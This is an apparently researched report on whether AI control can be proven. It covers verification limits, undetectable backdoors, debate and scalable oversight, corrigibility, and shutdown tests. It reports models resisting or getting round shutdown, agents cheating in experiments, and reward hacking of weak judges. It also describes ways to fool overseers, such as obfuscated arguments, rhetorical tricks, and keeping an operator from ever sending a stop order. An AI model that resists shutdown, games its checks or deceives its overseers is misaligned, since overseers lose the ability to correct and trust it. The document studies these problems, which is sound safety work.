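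Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concludes that the control problem is not solvable and that people can hope at best for safer AI, not AI that is "100% safe". He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a simple program for playing noughts and crosses. His conclusion is hard to dispute if the standard is 100% safety. He thinks anything less is insufficient when human survival is at stake, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no theorem can settle.

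Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This hardly matters for a drone, but it is a gap in the world model for a system that might discover new physics itself. That is probably one reason why Ammann excludes such systems.

The most thorough recent version is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026). It is partly a response to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that Rice's theorem stops being an obstacle if AI systems are finite and always halt. Real computers are finite, so in principle somebody could check every state, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking one finite system can be intractable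 in the worst case and that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems. He accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment.

Its more original argument is that no general algorithm can determine whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, because someone then has to verify the supervisor. This is a good reason not to treat a proof about today's version as permanent. But a developer could require a proof for each new version before it runs, and discard any version that lacks one. Gumbau Mezquita treats this approach, known as proof-carrying code, as giving up generality, speed or exactness, which seems right. A system that improved itself every hour would have to wait for each proof, and would lose any improvement it couldn't prove safe.

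### Would a limit on probability be easier?

If a small risk is acceptable, a proven limit on the probability of failure could be enough. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that allowing some error doesn't help much, because verifying safety remains "coNP-complete". For problems of this kind, a failure is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none. Yao concludes that for powerful AI, the check could take longer than the age of the universe.

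Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the hardest cases, and practical cases are often much easier. Fisher and colleagues describe a similarly hard problem, deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. The best program of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds on the same machine. An untrustworthy AI might produce hard cases on purpose, but a gatekeeper that requires a proof with every request can refuse those. Yao also assumes that safety means no catastrophe for any possible input. Limiting how often failures occur in ordinary use is a weaker requirement, and evaluators can estimate the failure rate by sampling, however complicated the program is. But they then face the problems of rare events and evaluation awareness again.

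### Hidden behaviour that nobody can find

Cryptographers have proved another kind of limit, which applies when someone has hidden a behaviour in a network. Dalrymple and colleagues mention work from 2021 on hidden triggers that are cryptographically hard to detect. The best-known theorems are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. If secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient tester can detect from inputs and outputs alone. For one training method, random Fourier features, the result also applies to inspectors who can see all the weights, assuming a certain mathematical problem is hard.

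These theorems assume a dishonest developer. They don't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident, and the stronger one doesn't cover large language models. Even so, they are more worrying for an outside inspector than Rice's theorem is. An inspector who receives a finished network from an untrusted developer can't count on finding everything the developer put in it, however good the tools become. The developer would have to let the inspector follow the training, or put the network behind a gatekeeper whose proof holds whatever the network does.

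### What a developer could still prove

The impossibility results show that no examiner could correctly judge every finished AI system. A regulator can instead require the developer to supply a proof, check it, and refuse permission if there isn't a valid one. Some safe systems would not qualify. The law would also have to require a new proof after each change to the system.

The most realistic proofs concern the hardware and software around a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably work only in a given place or for a limited time, or that have a remote off-switch. For the example claim from the start of this report, about 5,000 copies in a developer's data centres, engineers could try to prove that the software running the copies stops them all within a minute of receiving an authorised stop order, and that no copy can alter that software. The HACMS researchers proved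 something similar for their quadcopter, but only that a valid message would take effect "eventually", whereas a stop order needs a deadline.

Such a proof would be strong evidence for part of the claim. It would rule out a large class of software bugs that a model might exploit, and it wouldn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. It would not cover faulty chips or a copy of the model that had already reached somebody else's computers. It would also apply only after an operator sent the order, and a system that could talk to the operator might keep the operator from sending it.

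## Can weaker overseers check a stronger system?

A proven stop mechanism helps only if someone notices that a system is going wrong and an operator decides to stop it. Scalable oversight, in which less capable people or systems supervise a more capable system, relies mainly on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon.

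Other answers are as hard to check as to produce, or harder. If a system writes a million lines of software, it could hide a backdoor anywhere in the code, so a reviewer has to check all of it. If it recommends an economic policy, the results may take ten years to appear, and even then nobody will know what would have happened without the policy. Oversight is more promising where a mistake is hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points it out.

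### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having a second AI point out the mistakes. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Suppose one system claims that a bridge is safe and offers a calculation with 1,000 steps. The judge can't check them all, but the opponent can, and it objects that step 614 uses the wrong load. The judge then has to check only that step. If an honest debater can always point to an error the judge is able to check, lying is a losing strategy.

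A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that neither debater can find the mistake, even though both can tell the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives rules for debate with a worst-case guarantee, but only for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose answer doesn't depend on small errors in the intermediate steps. Proofs of this kind also assume a judge who reliably gets the simple steps right. Experiments can measure how far real judges fall short of that.

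The newest results with human judges are mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people read short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges picked the true statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is probably because a lone adviser can obscure the relevant evidence, a problem that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions from earlier experiments.

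So debate was better than a single adviser. But even the best arrangement, a weighted vote among several judges, was right only 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include a trick such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger, but a debater trained to win would select its tricks similarly. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the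 study didn't test this.

Debate doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the other two, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

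Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A superintelligent critic would be far better than any person at spotting wrong answers, though the judge would still need to be able to check its criticisms.

### What happens when models train on the verdicts

A model trained to win debates will look for weaknesses in the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by training a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with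 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can make training safer. But the judge was not far behind the model it was judging, since it could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. In early runs, the critic's critiques also kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to a fooled judge unless developers restrict the players. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to notice, but a subtler trick would be much harder to detect on questions where nobody has the true answers.

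*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes relying less on persuasion and having the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This seems sensible when such points exist, but two superintelligences might disagree about something that no person could verify, however much the models simplified it.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

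In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples, and a stronger one learns from the labels even though some are wrong. Researchers use the weak model as a stand-in for people and the strong one as a stand-in for a future system that surpasses them. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with true labels − weak model)

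Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on true labels. The strong model has then recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between 60% and 80%, or 0.75 of the gap.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot, and even unreliable labels can be enough to show it which of its abilities the task needs. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this with tests on hundreds of partly trained language models. Students outperformed their teachers only after enough pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

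In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. Two researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models on a task that involved judging chat replies. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

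Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the methods carried over unevenly to other settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but the second-best made performance on programming worse. Anthropic found no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, though it tried only one method in a simple form. Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry.

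Calculating the gap recovered requires the true answers. For a superintelligence, people would have those only for questions they could already settle another way, and they would have to assume that the method worked equally well on the rest. The student models in these experiments also had no reason to mislead anyone. A system that understood both what people wanted and what they would approve of could learn to aim for approval, and wherever people's labels were right, it would score the same as a system that aimed for what they wanted.

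### Chains of overseers

If people can supervise a system slightly more capable than themselves, they might use it to supervise a more capable one, and so on. *Trust Functions* (2026) tried this with weak-to-strong training, using each student as the next one's teacher and filtering out labels that were probably wrong. The gains compounded from one student to the next. This shows that a chain can pass on skill at knowledge questions, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, but the experiment did not measure whether it also passes on honesty.

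Engels and colleagues made the most direct attempt to calculate how often such a chain would hold. They treat each act of oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to evade it, and give both players Elo ratings, as in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

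Each AI model gets one rating for catching others and another for evading them. The paper compares these with the AI's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AIs gave the better reply. The paper models skill at a game as flat for AIs too weak to play it, then rising linearly with general ability, then levelling off once more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. The slope of the rising part is the number of points of skill an AI gains per point of general ability.

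The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other villagers which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
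| Hidden code flaws | Notice that a model has altered a program to fail on a particular input | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in Debate is close to what no oversight would achieve, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates. Success rates in the other games are much lower, but random players almost never win those games.

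The trends as models become more capable are more encouraging. In debate and wargames, greater capability helped overseers but hardly helped their opponents. In the code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those written by weaker models.

These numbers are poor forecasts for a superintelligence. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. Their general ability spanned only 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. In the wargames, the escape was fictional, and another language model decided whether it had happened.

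Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with current models. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examines a related assumption, that a judge's vulnerability depends on how far it lags behind the model in training. Judges of the same size from different model families differed widely, which suggests that a single number for the gap may not predict vulnerability well. But nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, the reverse of the situation with a superintelligence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

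### Why extra steps help and then hurt

The method may remain useful even after the measurements are out of date. Suppose the final system's general ability is 500 points above the first overseer's, and its skill at evading oversight is 300 points above that overseer's skill at catching it. Suppose also that both slopes are 1, so that each point of general ability adds one point to either skill. An overseer's skill at catching evasion is then 200 points (500 − 300) higher than an equally capable system's skill at evading it.

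If the chain has n equal steps, each system is 500/n points more capable than its overseer. Its lead in the game is 500/n − 200, and the chance that every step succeeds is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))^(−n)

| Steps | System's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
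| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance of success at each step, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. A third step raises that chance only from 43% to 55%, and three successes at 55% are less likely than two at 43%. Shrinking the steps further helps less and less, because even an overseer exactly as capable as the system it checks would win only 76% of the time. In a very long chain, each extra step therefore reduces the overall chance of success by about a quarter.

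A chain works well only if overseers start with a large advantage. With the same 500-point gap, a 99% chance of success would require an advantage of about 1,160 points with three steps, or 1,300 with one. Each further tenfold cut in the risk of failure requires another 400 points, so a failure rate of one in 100 million would require roughly 3,560 points with three steps.

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually let people estimate the Compton constant this way. Those games would also have to address a gap in the theory. The formula assumes that when the overseer wins, the system it checked becomes a trustworthy overseer for the next step. But in the code game, the overseer wins by catching a model that has planted a flaw. Developers would still have to turn that model into one they could trust, and make sure it hadn't just learned to hide its flaws better.

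A blind spot that similar models share, or an overseer that sides with the system it is supposed to check, could also defeat several steps at once. Adding more judges at the same level doesn't necessarily help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges can't recover information that an earlier one lost. Each overseer in a chain therefore needs its own access to the system.

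### Holding harm to a chosen rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting how cautious a system is according to how much harm it has recently done. At each step, the AI offers several possible actions and scores how useful each would be. One is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores for each action differ from their scores for the default. It chooses the action with the highest value of

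usefulness − λ × difference from the default

where λ is the level of caution. Afterwards, it updates λ according to whether the action did harm:

new λ = λ + η × (harm − target)

Here harm is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and η is the step size. With a target of 10% and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Caution therefore stays level when there are nine harmless actions for every harmful one, which is a harm rate of 10%.

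In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming tasks. On about half the tasks, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. The overseers were ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw only a few of the project's files. When the method always chose the most thorough solution, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a planted flaw. When the target for that rate was 10%, the actual rate was 9.7%. In a text adventure game with the same target, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 10.9%.

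The caution nearly halved the share of programming tasks the system solved, from 29.0% without oversight to 15.3% at the 10% target. The system solved 12.0% when it always took the default.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm rate can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the number of steps grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This holds even if the overseers are bad at recognising harm, as long as their scores for other actions differ at all from their scores for the default. With bad overseers, λ rises until the system takes the default most of the time. The result requires that the default is harmless and that somebody observes whether each action did harm. Observing harm was easy in the programming experiment, because the researchers knew where they had asked for flaws.

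(Some researchers also restrict and monitor models they do not trust, but they generally expect this to work for systems around human level and not for a superintelligence far beyond it.)

A superintelligence might do harm that nobody observes. If three out of four harmful actions looked harmless, the method would settle at an observed harm rate of 10% and a true rate of 40%. If all of them looked harmless, λ would fall to zero and the overseers would lose all influence. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in observing harm average out over time, while errors chosen by an adversary can leave a lasting excess of harm. The method can also handle delays in observing harm if they have a fixed limit, but a backdoor in a bank's software might do nothing for years.

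Even perfect observation wouldn't be enough if the first serious harm were a loss of control. The method becomes more cautious after something goes wrong, and by then people might no longer be able to change λ. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

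## Would a different design make control easier to show?

People can correct a system after it has done harm only if the system lets them. Some researchers want to design systems to accept correction from the start. Others want systems that have no goals to defend, or that are good at only one thing. Each design changes what evaluators would have to verify.

### Systems that accept correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates other systems. They thought failing to achieve this would be reason enough to abandon a project.

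A system can rarely achieve its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Programmers could add a penalty for deception, but the system would then gain by misleading people in ways the penalty doesn't cover.

Rewarding shutdown is no simpler. Suppose a system expects to score 100 points by finishing its task. If it gets 50 points for shutting down when someone presses a stop button, it scores more by keeping people away from the button, but if it gets 150, it scores more by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The natural fix is to give it exactly the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. It will then not sacrifice any points to make a press more or less likely.

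Soares and colleagues found two flaws in this fix, which they call utility indifference. If the system writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't try to make the machinery obey the stop button too, because its compensation makes up for any difference in its score. It may also press the button itself to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for a press is therefore 10 points, and the system expects 10 points however the coin lands.

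### Giving the machine a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a different approach, in which a machine aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving the off switch alone is therefore worth 4 points more than acting at once, because the person's decision uses information the machine lacks.

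That gain shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. It also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the action is good with probability p and the person decides wrongly with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. When p is above one half, asking is better only if

e < 1 − p

In other words, the machine should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is.

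| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a person who never errs | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

People would sometimes want a machine not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a superintelligence might consider every operator as unfit to decide as a toddler, and people would need the off switch most if it were wrong. Making the machine permanently unsure of what people want doesn't solve this, because, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, a machine that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

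The result also depends on who knows what. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the machine each have private information. Giving either of them more of this information can make the machine defer more or less often, even under ideal assumptions.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the more basic objection that programmers may make a mistake when they specify how the machine should learn what people want. Suppose they define the goal as people's inner satisfaction and assume they can always tell the machine when they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and resist being turned off before it had finished drugging everyone. Being uncertain about the facts would not make it doubt the flawed definition.

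To rely on the off-switch game, evaluators would have to verify that a system aims at what people want, is suitably uncertain what that is, and treats a stop order as evidence of it. With a neural network, they would have to do this by testing or inspection. The theorem gives developers a goal, but it doesn't make it much easier to check whether they have met it.

### Can a useful system be neutral about shutdown?

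In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to identify which assumptions cause the trouble by proving three theorems about agents whose choices follow some ordinary-looking rules.

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcomes in which its button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcomes in which someone presses it will try to cause a press. An agent with no preference either way could avoid this, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short or a long run, with zero to five discoveries in each, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts when comparing runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason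 to influence the button.

According to the third theorem, patient agents will give up something they value now to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent that would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that nobody in the first theorem's setting has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to keep something disgusting it has found and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that gives human preferences even moderate weight would take an urgent order to stop into account, because the order is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen. Thorstad also rejects the argument in Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which assumes that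 training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits the training data. On that assumption, most such sets of goals can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. But a model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

I think Thorstad is right that these theorems don't show that capable systems will resist shutdown. But that only helps a little if a developer has to show that a particular system won't. Thornley explains why this is hard even if the developer has trained the system to leave its shutdown button alone. The system may have learned to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, such as blocking the button, and not others, such as building a decoy button or talking people out of pressing the real one. Its aversion to these tricks may also be too weak to stop it when it finds an unusually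 good opportunity to achieve its goal.

Thornley's preferred solution is to drop the requirement that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines a similar idea with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

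This design helps evaluators because they can count how often an agent chooses each length. Thorstad objects that it wastes opportunities, because the agent keeps choosing the short game about half the time even if the long one offers far more coins. A developer under commercial pressure might not accept that. The grid agents also had no operators to deceive, so their results show that training can produce this neutrality in a simple setting, but not that it would survive in a superintelligence.

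### Do current models stop when told to?

In tests first published in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

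Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they told three leading models how to let themselves be shut down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model, which counts against an instinct for self-preservation. This is good evidence that most of the original behaviour came from models trying to finish the task they had been given. But a developer would have to show that the system stops when ordered to. A system that keeps running because it misread the order has still failed to stop, and an operator in an emergency may not phrase the order well.

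*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with one source of ambiguity by giving models a way to check that an order came from a trusted operator. The researchers tested seven models by inserting six kinds of shutdown order at various points in 150 recorded programming tasks and sessions, which produced 63,000 responses. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

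Some models checked that an order was genuine and still didn't obey. In the recordings of real developers' work, such cases made up 60.8% of the failures. The models often gave mundane reasons. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the failures in those recordings, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a clerical error than resistance.

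When the models had no way to check whether orders were genuine, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Ignoring an unverified order can be right, because an attacker could have sent it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files the models had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A developer therefore has to show that a system obeys orders, but only from the right people.

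The low failure rates are less reassuring than 63,000 responses might suggest. Four models had no failures in 3,000 responses each on the developer sessions. If those responses were independent, the rule of three would put each model's failure rate below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions, and if responses within a session tended to go the same way, the upper limit would be nearer 6%. AI judges also easily identified most of the transcripts as tests, although the developer sessions looked about as natural as real use.

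A larger gap is that the models had no opportunity to prevent an order. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as a sequence in which an AI system chooses an action that may influence a person, the person responds, and the system decides whether to obey. Whether the system and any others it has created actually stop is a separate matter. Biyani and colleagues tested only the decision to obey, and they point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never sending an order.

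### Requirements and rules for control

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, a paper published in May, propose a broader set of requirements:

- Authority: orders from the people in charge override the system's task.
- Interruptibility: people can stop it in time.
- Runtime enforceability: the surrounding software can block its actions, so control doesn't depend on training alone.
- Persistence: a restriction still applies many steps later.
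- Auditability: people can inspect a record of what happened.

Evaluators can turn most of these into measurements, such as the time between a stop order and the last action, or the share of restrictions still in force after 100 steps. Li and colleagues began this work with 900 risky tasks for software agents. An agent based on GPT-5.2 continued towards a forbidden goal in 63% of them, and in 58% or 59% with publicly available safeguards added. It often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the goal. The researchers generated the tasks using techniques for tricking models into harmful behaviour, so these rates partly measure how easily the agent is tricked. A model that falls for such a trick may still stop promptly when its operator tells it to. Li and colleagues call their proposed architecture a design target and don't say how well a system would have to score.

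Companies are also writing requirements of this kind for themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements are clear and sensible, and evaluators could test models against them. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes how the company wants its models to behave and is not evidence that they do.

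### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio would rather avoid building superintelligent agents until people know how to control them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely, or as a guardrail for agents.

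As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would work much like the drone's gatekeeper, but with an estimated probability instead of a proof. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software blocks it if that chance is above a limit.

The estimate has to allow for the possibility that the system's best theory is wrong. Suppose it has three theories about what an action would do:

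| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 0.77%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the action. A more cautious guardrail would use the worst prediction from any reasonably plausible theory. If that means any theory with a probability of at least 5%, the worst prediction is B's 2%, so the guardrail would block the action.

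*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and other colleagues, proves limits on the risk using this kind of cautious search. The proofs assume that the true theory is among those the system considers and that it started with enough weight. If C were true in the example, the real risk would be 50%, not 2%. Lowering the cut-off to 1% would include C, but if the cut-off kept falling, the guardrail would eventually block almost everything. The system must also calculate the probabilities correctly, which a neural network can do only approximately, and somebody has to define harm.

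Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported that LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block them when necessary. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, says the researchers are still building the system. A safety case for a design can show which properties the finished system would need, but evaluators would still have to check that it has them.

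Some of that checking would be easier than for an agent. Evaluators could score the system's forecasts on questions with known answers, and it couldn't do much harm until somebody acted on its forecasts. But good scores on ordinary questions wouldn't show that the system, used as a guardrail, could judge a superintelligent agent's unfamiliar plans, particularly if the agent looked for plans whose danger the system underestimated.

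Evaluators would also have to verify that the predictor had not acquired goals. A system rewarded during training for accurate forecasts of real events might learn to make its forecasts come true. If it predicted that a bank would fail, for example, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, and asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. These measures remove an obvious incentive to influence events, but they don't prove that no other goal has developed inside the network.

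Even a predictor with no goals could become part of an agent. A programmer could ask it which action would most probably achieve some aim, carry out that action, tell it what happened and ask again. Today's AI agents began as text predictors. The developer would therefore have to show both that the predictor was harmless by itself and that nobody could steal its weights or use it in this way, which would take evidence about security and people as much as about AI.

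### Settling for narrow systems

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of safety research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, such as chess. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. We can be fairly confident that MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down, and that it couldn't stop them even if it did.

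Control is much easier to show for a narrow program, because evaluators can check what data it learned from, what information it receives and what its outputs can affect. If a developer tells a general model to discuss only chess, the model still contains information about operators, computers and tests, so evaluators would have to show that the restriction always holds.

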